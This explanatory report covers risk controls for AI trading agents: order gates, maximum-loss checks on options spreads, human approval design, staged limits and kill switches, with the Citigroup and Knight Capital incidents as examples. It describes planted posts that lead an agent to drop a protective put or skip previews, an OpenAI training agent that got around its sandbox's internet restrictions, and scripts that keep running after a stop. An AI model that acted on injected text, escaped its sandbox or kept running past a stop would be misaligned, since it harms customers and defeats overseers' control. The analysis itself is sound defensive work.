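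The cap on each event is the main addition to the algorithm above. On one day in March 2026, Raven-Agent's candidates included contracts on whether crude oil would reach $100, $105, $110 or $120 by the end of the month. An agent that bet $500 against each would place four orders that were each within a $500 limit per order, but it would lose all four bets if oil jumped to $120. A cap on each event requires a list of which contracts belong together. Polymarket groups its contracts by event, but a stock exchange has no such list of shares that tend to fall on the same day, such as those of chip makers.

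Raven-Agent's code bases each stake on the model's forecast. If the model gives a contract probability p of paying out, the contract costs q and the account is worth W, the stake is

¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × W,

or zero if p is below q. This is a quarter of what the Kelly criterion, a formula for long-run growth, would recommend if p were correct. For the $100 oil contract, the agent put the chance that oil would stay below that price at 82%, while the market price was 34.6 cents. On a $10,000 account the formula gives a stake of about $1,812. The model cannot change the formula, but it supplies p, so a confident mistake produces a large order. The caps don't use p, and they apply however sure the model is.

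Wang and colleagues tested the design by replaying archived forecasts. Betting $10 on every forecast the model favoured lost 10.7% of the money staked. Betting more when the model's estimated advantage was larger lost 55.5%. Raven-Agent's filters reduced the loss to 4.7% with $10 stakes, and the agent made 15.9% when it set the stakes itself.

This is weak evidence for the five constraints. The filtered versions made only 42 trades, and at $10 stakes the 95% confidence interval for the return ran from −20.6% to +11.5%. The replay never used the stop-loss, because it held positions until the event or a fixed evaluation date. The filters also removed forecasts in which the model had little confidence, so the constraints alone don't explain the result. The 55.5% loss is more useful for designing a gate, because it came from letting the model's confidence set the stakes on unfiltered trades.

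### Options and the missing leg

When an agent buys shares or prediction contracts with cash, a limit on the order's size also limits the possible loss. This is not true of options. A US stock option gives its buyer the right to trade 100 shares at a fixed price, the *strike*, on or before an expiry date. A *call* is a right to buy and a *put* is a right to sell.

The buyer of an option pays a *premium* and cannot lose more than that. The seller keeps the premium but takes on an obligation. A put seller may have to buy the shares at the strike price even if they have become worthless. A call seller who doesn't own the shares may have to deliver them however high the price has risen, so the possible loss has no limit.

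Traders often contain this risk by buying a second option in the same order. They call the combination a *spread* and each option in it a *leg*. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give the example of an agent that sells a put with a $100 strike and buys a put with a $95 strike. It collects $1 a share on balance, or $100 per contract. Below $95, whatever it loses on the first put it recovers on the second, so the most it can lose is

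(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

If the agent drops the $95 put, the maximum becomes

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

| Stock price at expiry | Result with both puts | Result without the $95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

(In practice the agent would collect more than $1 a share if it did not have to pay for the second put, so its losses in the last column would be slightly smaller.)

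The two columns match until the stock falls below $95, so an attacker could easily encourage the mistake by posting that the protective put costs money and rarely pays out. That is true in most months, so a filter for false claims would not flag it. The agent would still predict that the stock will hold up, so a monitor for sudden changes of direction would not detect anything either.

A $500 limit per order can't distinguish between the two versions. If the gate values the order by its premium, both are worth a few hundred dollars at most and pass. If it uses the value of the 100 shares underlying the contract, both are worth about $10,000 and it rejects them, including the safe one.

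The gate has to compute the maximum loss instead. For options on one stock with the same expiry date, a graph of profit against the stock price at expiry is made of straight lines that bend only at the strikes. The largest loss is therefore at a stock price of zero or at one of the strikes, unless the account has sold more calls than its shares and purchased calls cover. The loss is then unlimited, and the gate rejects the order. The spread loses $400 if the stock ends at zero or $95 and gains $100 if it ends at $100. Under a $500 loss limit, the gate accepts the spread and rejects the single put.

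The check should take the legs from the order itself and calculate the maximum loss in its own code, because an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools could supply a false figure. Wang and Saxena found such a check in only 4 of the 22 systems they examined that can place orders.

Checking the whole order isn't always enough, because some brokers handle the legs separately. If the $100 put sells and the $95 put doesn't fill, the account is left with a short put that can lose $9,900. Wang and Saxena recommend also computing each leg's worst loss and rejecting the order if any of them exceeds the cap. Taken literally, this rule would reject the $400 spread too, because the short put in it always has a larger worst loss than the spread.

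It is more practical to check each leg individually only when the legs can fill separately. If the broker accepts the spread as a single order, both legs fill together and checking the whole order is enough. Otherwise, the gate can release the buy order for the protective put first and wait for it to fill before releasing the sell order for the other put, though the price may move in the meantime.

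The same danger arises when the agent closes the spread. Selling the $95 put on its own is a closing order, so a simple exemption for closing orders would allow it, even though the sale exposes the account to the $9,900 loss. For an account with options, the gate should first compute the maximum loss on everything the account would hold after the order, and grant the exemption only if that loss is no higher than before.

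The calculation is exact only at expiry. The buyer of an option can often exercise it early, which may leave the account with 100 shares per contract that the agent had not planned to own. The gate must then recompute the account's risk from the new holdings.

### Bad orders within budget

An order can pass every check and still be a bad one, and options are again a clear example. They cost more when traders expect the stock to move a lot, as they often do before a company reports its results. The expected movement that an option's price reflects is its *implied volatility*, which usually drops after the announcement.

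In another of Wang and Saxena's examples, an agent buys a 30-day call at an implied volatility of 80%, which then falls to 25%. The agent loses money unless the stock rises by more than 8.7%. An attacker could make the agent overpay by exaggerating the coming news, even if the agent was right that the stock would rise. The loss could not exceed the premium, so an order within the budget would pass the maximum-loss check.

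How much an agent can lose within its limits depends on how well it trades, and early results are poor. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had AI models trade with real money on prediction markets. According to Wang and colleagues, six leading models each started with $10,000 on the US exchange Kalshi and traded for 57 days. Code prevented them from putting more than 15% into one market or spending money they did not have. These limits held, but the models frequently ignored the risk guidance in their prompts. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their starting balance.

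The experiment supports putting limits in code, but it also shows that a concentration cap does little for a trader who keeps choosing badly. A 5% loss stop would have blocked new purchases by all six models at some point during their losses. It would also block purchases by a good strategy in an ordinary bad week, and the customer would have to decide, with little evidence, whether to turn trading back on.

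### Which actions suit a gate

Orders are unusually easy to check because an order has a few fields with known meanings, and its worst loss can often be calculated from them. The check doesn't depend on why the agent wants to trade, so a persuasive post cannot get an order approved if it exceeds the limits. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend making this check the main defence, with filters on incoming text as a second layer.

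Some orders have no useful maximum loss. The seller of a futures contract can lose an unlimited amount, and the buyer can lose the contract's full value, which is usually several times the deposit behind it. A strict maximum-loss rule would therefore forbid most futures trading. A customer who wants to trade futures has to rely on size limits and a loss stop, and accept the risk that the price will jump past the stop.

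Payments are simpler to limit because a payment can't lose more than its amount. Coinbase lets agents buy market data from a list of approved providers and caps each payment at 5 USDC, or about $5. The payments are irreversible, but a single mistake loses at most that much. Coinbase warns in its documentation that its servers don't enforce a research budget stated in the prompt, so a customer should not count on it to limit total spending.

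Running code is much harder to gate. A one-line command can start a script whose effects depend on its contents, the files on the machine and what other computers send back. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish, and similar results cover most other questions about what programs do. A gate can block known dangerous commands, but a script can often reach the same result another way, such as by downloading a second script. Allowing only a few fixed commands is safer, but an agent restricted like that can't do much programming.

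When an agent runs code, limiting the machine is better than judging each command. The customer can let the agent write and test strategies on a computer that holds no API key, has no browser logged in to the broker and can connect only to the services the task needs. Strategies developed there can then reach the market only as proposed orders, which the gate can check.

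## Human approval and how much freedom to give the agent

An order can stay within every limit and still be one the customer never wanted. Having a person approve each order would catch many of these, and it takes almost no time for a customer who trades twice a week. But reviewing the orders of an agent that trades hundreds of times a day would take hours, and people who approve many requests in a row tend to stop reading them.

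### Five degrees of freedom

Wang and Saxena sort trading agents by how much stands between the model and the market. Their scale has five levels.

| Level | How an order gets to the market | Can it trade while the customer sleeps? | Demand on the customer's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The customer places it | No | High for every trade |
| Veto only | Ordinary code proposes it, and the agent may block it | Yes | Low |
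| Approval of every order | The agent proposes it, and the customer releases it | No | Grows with the number of orders |
| Skippable approval | The agent proposes it, and the customer may or may not see it | Often | Whatever the customer chooses to give |
| Automatic within limits | The agent proposes it, and the order gate releases it | Yes | Low per order, but somebody has to set the limits and read the results |

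An agent that only gives advice cannot place a bad order itself, but it can persuade the customer to place one. Trading this way is also slow, because the customer has to read the advice and type in the order.

A less familiar option is the veto-only agent, such as alpaca-options-agent, one of the open-source projects Wang and Saxena examined. A fixed risk check selects the candidate trades, and the model can only reject them. An attacker who plants text could make this agent reject a good trade but not invent a bad one. The customer gives up much of what a language model is good at, such as finding an unusual company in industry reports. As with the order gate's limits, orders that close a position should be exempt from the veto.

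Requiring a person to approve every order adds a human check while still using the model's ideas, but it slows trading. Only 3 of the 26 systems in the study require this in every configuration. Skippable approval is more convenient, because a new customer can start by checking every order and check less later. Its main danger is that the customer may believe a person is still checking when nobody is.

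The level of human approval alone doesn't determine how risky an agent is. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation both require the customer to approve every order from an AI tool, but the agent can still propose any order the account permits, including some with unlimited losses. Approval limits how often the agent acts but doesn't cap the loss from a single order. An automatic agent that can buy $50 of an index fund each week is much safer than a supervised one that sells uncovered calls.

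### What makes an approval real

Wang and Saxena recommend that a confirmation travel through a channel the agent does not control, apply to one exact order, and show the maximum loss as the broker calculates it. A broker could do this as follows:

1. The agent proposes an order. The broker stores it without sending it to the market.
2. The broker's code calculates the order's maximum loss and its *hash*, a short code derived from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single digit.
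3. The broker sends the order and the maximum loss to the app on the customer's phone.
4. The customer approves with a PIN or a face scan, and the app returns the approval with the hash.
5. The broker checks that the hash matches the stored order, sends the order once and cancels the approval.

The customer should approve orders on a phone because an agent that can operate the customer's browser could press an approval button there. Without a hash tying the approval to the exact order, the customer could approve ten shares and the agent could send an order for a thousand. The approval should also expire within minutes because the price may change before the customer responds.

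The maximum loss is the part most likely to change the customer's mind. In the earlier example of the missing $95 put, the possible loss rose from $400 to $9,900, but the order still looks like a routine trade that brings in a small premium. The customer doesn't see the planted post that led to the order, or any obvious sign that something is missing. Showing the $9,900 next to the order would at least give the customer a reason to question it.

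Most reviewers cannot check some of the claims an agent makes. An agent might justify an option purchase by stating that implied volatility is unusually low, which the customer cannot verify from a chart of the stock's price. For options, a person can judge whether the order matches the request, but code should check the arithmetic.

### Approval at tastytrade and Robinhood

tastytrade, a US broker, publishes an MCP server that customers run on their own machines. According to tastytrade's *MCP Server*, an agent must first submit each order as a *dry run*, which checks the order without sending it. The server then issues a token that works once, for 60 seconds, and only for that order. This is a good way to tie a confirmation to an exact order. But Wang and Saxena point out that the agent that requests the token can also redeem it, and tastytrade's documentation still described the same arrangement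 in November 2026. The customer has no part in the exchange. A careless agent may notice its mistake in the dry-run result, while an agent that follows an attacker's instructions will just complete both steps.

In its announcement of the server, tastytrade tells customers that any action that places or changes an order needs "a separate confirmation". This confirmation does not always have to come from a person, though many readers will assume it does. The customer's AI application asks for permission when the agent first uses each tool, but the customer can allow the tool from then on, and after that the token is the only confirmation left. The company states in its disclosures that customers can use the server for unattended trading and are responsible for the results. The server also has a read-only switch and a default cap of $50,000 on the buying power an order can use. The cap limits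 order size, so it cannot replace the loss calculation.

Kraken has a weaker version of the same idea. Its MCP server places an order or makes a withdrawal only if the agent includes a field acknowledging the danger. The agent fills in the field itself, and whoever starts the server can turn the requirement off.

At Robinhood, the approval step depends on which agent the customer uses. At the launch, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate". Robinhood's help page warns that customers who connect an outside agent such as Claude can tell it to skip this step. They do this in ordinary language, which the agent reads in the same stream of text as news and social media posts. A planted sentence that imitates the customer's instruction might therefore also make the agent skip the preview, unless the AI application requires the customer to approve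 each tool call with a click.

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a product page from October, lists trade approvals as on by default for the in-app agent. It also advertises a coming feature that lets agents research and trade continuously. Customers who want agents to trade overnight will have to turn approvals off or be awake to give them.

Robinhood's credit card for AI agents has a better rule. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, customers who choose to approve purchases do so in Robinhood's banking app, which is separate from the agent. Those who opt out of approvals must set a monthly limit. A broker could similarly require customers to set a loss limit before turning off trade approvals.

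### The trader who clicked OK on $196 billion

Even a real approval depends on the person reading what they approve. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator.

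The trader did check the size, but only in one field. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the safety of UK banks, 65 of them were *hard blocks*, which a trader could not override. The rest were *soft blocks*, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A final confirmation box showed the remaining 291 orders, worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

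Citigroup's trading algorithm started selling in small pieces. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after entering the order. An index of European shares fell about 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators later fined it £61.6 million in total.

The staff monitoring the trades didn't catch the mistake in time. The desk that normally monitored them was on leave, and its replacements didn't act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader discovered the mistake through a separate risk system, which showed an unexpected and rapidly growing bet against European stocks.

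The Citigroup incident involved no AI, but it bears directly on approval design. A professional approved an order more than 3,000 times too large, even though the true total was on the screen. Someone checking an agent's order has less reason to know what the total should be. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and London added one, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the incident. The warnings that allowed no override worked as intended on the orders they covered, but the trader dismissed the others without reading them. The order gate should therefore automatically block any order that nobody should ever approve.

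### How carefully people review agents

The best recent figures come from programming, where people have been approving agents' actions for longer. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to *approval fatigue*, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's August 2026 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of these requests.

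That number alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and should be approved. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The website Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the classifier's rate did not decline.

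These results call for some caution because Anthropic used them to justify making automatic review the default in its own product. Another reason for caution is that many people find a shell command harder to read than an order for 100 shares. But the decline within a session is a problem for any long series of approvals, and a busy trading agent would require such a series every day.

Even an attentive customer has time to review only so many orders. If an agent places 400 orders a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing them all takes 3.3 hours, about half of the US stock market's trading day. At that pace, a customer with 20 minutes to spare can review only 40 of them, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to check an options order.

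Asking customers to approve a plan instead of each order could reduce the load. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. This may partly be because plans are more often wrong or depend more on taste, but the gap suggests that people do read them. A customer could make one decision instead of thirty by approving a plan to sell three technology stocks and put up to $5,000 into two bond funds by Friday. The order gate would then accept only orders that fit the plan.

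Users also give agents more freedom over time. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. After 750 sessions the share was above 40%, and users interrupted the agent in roughly 9% of turns, up from 5%, according to Blockchain News. Manual approval was the default, so some of the change may be people adjusting the settings to their taste, according to the study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

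Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead intervene when they see trouble. This is reasonable in programming, where a user can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It works less well in trading, because an order may fill before the user intervenes.

### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot should let a person stop it. In the model, the robot wants to benefit the person but is unsure how good an action would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

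To put made-up numbers on this, suppose a trade has a 60% chance of being worth +100 to the customer and a 40% chance of being worth −200. If the agent acts at once, the average result is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

If the agent does nothing, the result is 0. If it waits for a customer who always judges correctly, the customer allows the good trades and stops the bad ones, so the result is 0.6 × 100 = 60. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a customer is never worse than acting or doing nothing, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out well or badly.

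Now suppose the customer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the trade is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 100 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 200 × e = 60 − 140e.

If the customer is wrong 10% of the time, waiting for their decision is still worth 46. At an error rate of about 43%, waiting is worth no more than not trading.

Tired reviewers approve too much. If the customer approves every good trade and a share m of the bad ones, waiting is worth 60 − 80m. If customers caught bad trades as rarely as the people in Anthropic's test caught dangerous commands, m would be 86.4% and waiting would be worth about −9, which is worse than having no agent. The customer would have to catch a quarter of the bad trades to break even.

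If the agent is more reliable, with 95% of its trades worth +100 and 5% worth −200, acting at once is worth 85 and waiting is worth 95 − 105e. Asking the customer is now better only if the customer's error rate is below about 9.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But if the bad 5% are worth −2,000 each, as they might be for an agent that sells uncovered options, acting at once is worth −5. Waiting is then worth 95 − 195e, so asking is better even if the customer is wrong 45% of the time.

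The paper's simplified model assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, which poorly describes the Citigroup trader. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the paper's specific assumptions about errors and beliefs, and shows that the robot's best choice still depends on only five statistics. Neither paper accounts for the customer's time. If checking a trade loses the customer c, through time spent or a worse price, then c must be subtracted from the value of waiting.

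The model also assumes that the person knows whether the action is good, which nobody knows about a trade in advance. Customers are far better at recognising an order they didn't ask for than at predicting which stock will rise, so they will make fewer errors if the question on the approval screen is "Did you want to sell this?" rather than "Is this a good trade?"

### Speed and irreversible losses

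The case for giving agents more authority is strongest where delay increases risk. For example, a customer might hold options that behave like 100 shares of a stock and offset them by shorting 100 shares. After the price rises, the options might behave like 140 shares, so the agent has to short another 40 to keep the position balanced. Traders call this hedging, and it can require an order every few minutes. If the customer has to approve each order, the account is not fully hedged until they respond, which can take all night if they are asleep.

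Reviewers have limited attention, and a person who approves nearly everything adds delay but little protection, and may feel safer than they are. The Bank of England's deputy governor called a human check on every agent action "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

One argument for giving an agent less authority is that a filled order is usually final, as some Binance customers learned in 2018. An agent can make a hundred good trades and then lose more on the next one than it gained on all of them.

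Agents also act on information that nobody has checked. Wang and Saxena found that none of the 26 systems verified the sources of their text or compared market data with an independent feed. Human approval only partly solves this, because the customer may have read the same false report as the agent. But a person can wait a day or call somebody, and is harder for an attacker to reach at the moment the order goes out.

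These arguments mostly concern different orders, so the customer can give the agent more freedom with some orders than with others. The agent can automatically make small trades, as well as hedges that the order gate has calculated will reduce the account's maximum loss or its exposure. Orders that sell options, borrow money, buy a new kind of product or exceed a set size can wait for approval. That leaves perhaps five requests a day out of 400 orders, few enough for a person to read. An attacker would then target the automatic orders, so their combined size needs a tight limit.

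### Raising the limits in stages

A new agent has no track record, so its customer has little basis for choosing a limit. A sensible approach is to give the agent almost no authority at first and extend it as evidence accumulates. The amounts below are only examples.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Propose orders that nobody sends | 100 proposals with no wrong product, account or quantity |
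| Full approval | Trade $1,000, with approval of every order | The customer rarely has a reason to refuse, and planted test messages don't produce bad orders |
| Small automatic trades | Place orders up to $100 alone and ask about the rest | 300 automatic orders with no serious error, and the limits and stop button work when tested |
| Larger automatic trades | Place orders up to $200 alone, then more | The same checks again after each increase, including some days of sharp price moves |

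The simulation should use real prices and, if possible, the customer's real portfolio, as FinAgent Orchestration's trial mode does. tastytrade's test environment is less suitable for judging a strategy because it does not supply ordinary price quotes and erases its trades every 24 hours. It mainly shows whether the agent can use the tools correctly. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart*, a guide for AI agents, tells them to stay in the test environment until everything works and to get explicit human approval before trading real money. The guide cannot enforce these instructions, and the company's MCP server connects to real accounts by default.

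Profit is poor evidence for raising an agent's limit, since a reckless agent can have a good quarter. Errors are more informative, but it takes many orders to show that they are rare. If an agent has placed n orders without a serious error, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. After 300 such orders, the rate could still be as high as about 1%.

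If a bad order can lose its whole value, and L is the limit per order, then the average loss from such errors is at most about

(3 / n) × L

per order. With 300 clean orders and a $100 limit, that is $1. Raising the limit to $1,000 makes it $10, and the customer would need 3,000 clean orders to bring it back to $1. At ten orders a week, that would take almost six years. Few retail customers will ever have a record long enough to justify a large limit per order, so a customer who wants one is mostly relying on the deposit and the loss stop.

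The rule also assumes that future orders will resemble past ones. An attacker can wait until the limits are high, and the customer learns little in a calm market about how the agent would behave in a crash. The table therefore includes planted messages and volatile days. Switching to a new AI model also makes the record a less reliable guide, because the earlier orders came from different software. The customer should go back at least one stage after such a change or any serious error.

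Each increase should expire unless the customer renews it. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, Citigroup raised this limit to 15% because of volatility at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. The limit was still 15% on the morning of the $444 billion mistake. The 5% limit would have suspended more of the orders, and Citigroup restored it four days later.

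## Kill switches: stopping an agent that is already trading

An agent with permission to trade on its own will sometimes go wrong between the customer's checks, and somebody then has to stop it. A kill switch lets the customer disconnect the agent by pressing a button. However, the agent may have been trading badly for some time before anyone presses the button, and it may place more orders before the stop takes effect. The customer also still owns whatever the agent bought.

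### How long a stop takes

A stop has five stages:

1. Detection: a person or a monitor notices that something is wrong.
2. Decision: a person or a rule determines that the agent must stop.
3. Transmission: the command travels to the system that will carry it out.
4. Effect: that system begins to refuse the agent's requests.
5. Clean-up: somebody cancels the waiting orders and deals with the positions.

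Suppose the agent sends r orders a second, and the first four stages take T seconds in total. It then sends r × T orders after things go wrong. If each order loses an amount c at once, through fees and bad prices, and the agent leaves positions worth P that fall by a fraction f before the clean-up is over, the total loss is about

r × T × c + P × f.

For example, an agent stuck in a loop might buy $100 of a thinly traded coin every two seconds. The customer notices after ten minutes, hesitates for four and needs another minute to find the button. By then the agent has placed 450 orders and bought $45,000 of the coin. At 1% per order, fees and bad prices have cost $450. If the coin falls 10% before the customer can sell, they lose about $4,500 more.

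Finding the button a minute sooner would have prevented 30 of those orders. An order gate with a limit of $2,000 per 24 hours would have prevented 430, because the agent would have used up the limit in about 40 seconds. A retail customer with tight limits can therefore use a fairly slow kill switch, whereas without limits even a fast one depends on somebody noticing the problem.

Deciding whether to stop an agent can take longer than every other step in stopping it. In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got around the internet restrictions of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI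 Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A trading agent that places one order a minute would have placed nearly 170 in that time.

Stopping by default can shorten the decision stage. For its own research, OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. A trading customer could apply the same rule with a one-minute limit, so that an unanswered phone alert stops the agent. The customer would miss some trades, mostly at night. An automatic halt removes the decision stage, but only for problems that somebody foresaw and wrote a rule for.

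### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a conventional trading program malfunctioned and its staff took 45 minutes to stop it. Knight normally accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

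Knight used a router called SMARS to split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send those to the exchanges. Knight had written code for a retail-order programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that morning. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

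Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to a different part of the router and did not test Power Peg again. In late July 2012, Knight installed the new code on the router's servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg, which could no longer stop itself once the parent order was filled.

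The first warnings arrived at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, the staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 parent orders and repeatedly sent child orders for them. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to the router. The server sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, according to the SEC (2013), which announced a $12 million penalty. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

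Knight had several controls that could have stopped this, but each had a gap. Its price check did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Many of the unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, which no software enforced. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing that limit automatically would probably have ended the incident almost immediately.

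Senior staff saw the positions building up at the open. But Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, only displayed positions after the trades had happened. Knight had not linked it to order entry, so it could not block further orders, however large the positions grew. PMON raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to memorize them. When trading was heavy, it also fell behind and showed the wrong figures.

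Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and further parent orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

The decision stage therefore took up most of the 45 minutes. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They should have been able to disconnect the router immediately and look for the cause afterwards, since disconnecting it did not require knowing what was wrong. But it would have interrupted business for many customers, and staff without instructions may well hesitate to do that on their own authority.

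When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost the $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined value. Nearly all of the loss falls in the second term of the formula above, although the positions existed only because the delay was so long.

### Where to cut the connection

A customer can stop an agent at several points, and something keeps running after each of them.

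| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | New text, and so new tool calls | Scripts the agent has already started |
| The agent's process | The harness and its loop | Separate scripts, scheduled tasks, other copies of the agent |
| Key or token | New requests with that credential | The agent, other credentials, sometimes tokens already issued |
| Order gate | Orders that go through the gate | The agent, and any route around the gate |
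| Broker | Trading in the account | The agent, and its accounts at other brokers |
| Exchange | Orders at that exchange | The agent, and trading at other exchanges |

Stopping an agent in any of these ways doesn't sell anything, so its positions stay open. Orders waiting at an exchange usually stay there too, unless somebody cancels them.

OpenAI's Control Room stops a research job by cutting off its model output. OpenAI announced it on November 9, 2026, in a statement reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026). Control Room covers the company's research systems, not its customers' agents. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), it gives each research job an identifier when the job starts. Whenever the job needs model output, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the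 engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitor or a researcher has ended the job, the engine refuses its requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs, while all jobs get their model output through a few shared pieces of software. A job with faulty code therefore cannot ignore the stop. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job may keep running without the model. This is a serious gap for trading, because if an agent has written and started a script that buys a stock every minute, the script will go on buying without the model.

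The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache, which saves recent permissions so that the engine doesn't have to check every request with Control Room. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of saved check. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. It has published no independent test results, according to CIOL, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many alarms were false.

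Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how quickly the agent trades. Knight sent 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second, and at that rate a 35-second delay would let through about 52,000 orders. This is only an illustration, since Control Room has nothing to do with trading and no language model writes orders that fast, though a script started by one might. An agent that trades once a minute would place at most one more order. The 35 seconds also start only after the decision to stop. In OpenAI's September incident, that delay would have added less than 0.5% to the two and a half hours that staff took.

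Cutting off an agent's credentials can involve a similar delay. B2Trader, a trading platform for brokers' customers, lets an outside agent trade without confirmation of each order. B2Broker's *Full-access safety* explains that withdrawing consent only prevents the agent from getting a new access token. Its existing token stays valid until it expires, and the broker has no kill switch to cancel it immediately. B2Broker therefore tells customers to disconnect the agent in their AI application as well.

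Disconnecting the AI application works if no other program has the token. If an attacker has copied the token, the copy keeps working until it expires, even after the application is disconnected. B2Broker describes the token's lifetime as short but doesn't give a figure. If it were five minutes, a program that sends one order a second could place 300 more orders after the customer withdrew consent.

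A broker can close this gap by checking, on every order, whether the customer has withdrawn permission. The extra work is trivial for a retail account that places a few orders a minute. Coinbase already offers something close to this, in that setting the spending limit to zero pauses all agent orders.

The broker is the best place to stop a retail agent because all its orders for that account go through the broker's systems, whichever program sends them. But a complete freeze also stops the customer from selling. An exchange can cut off an entire broker, but that would stop every customer of the broker because of one faulty agent. The customer therefore needs more than one kind of stop, in a sensible order:

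1. Switch off agent trading at the broker, or set the order gate to refuse the agent's orders.
2. Cancel the agent's waiting purchases, using a different key.
3. Revoke the agent's key and disconnect it in the AI application.
4. Copy the agent's logs, then shut down its process and any scripts it started.
5. Watch the broker's record of trades until nothing new appears.

The second step, cancelling open orders, needs its own key because a customer who first revokes the only key may have no quick way to cancel fifty orders. Kraken's cancel-only permission is well suited to this second key.

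### Cancelling, freezing or selling

A kill switch should cancel orders that would open or enlarge a position and keep those that would only reduce one. Cancelling all orders would also remove any stop-loss orders, just when nobody is trading the account.

The customer can then leave the positions as they are or sell them. Suppose the agent has bought $5,000 of a thinly traded coin. Selling everything at once might push the price down and cost 8%, or $400. Selling gradually over a day might cost 2%, or $100, but the price could easily move by 5%, or $250, in either direction during that day. Most customers who bought with their own cash can wait.

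If the account has borrowed money or sold uncovered options, the loss can exceed the deposit, so those positions should be closed first. Knight could not wait for better prices either, because its positions caused problems with the minimum capital that a broker must hold. Automatic selling is also dangerous when many agents sell at once, because together they push the price down.

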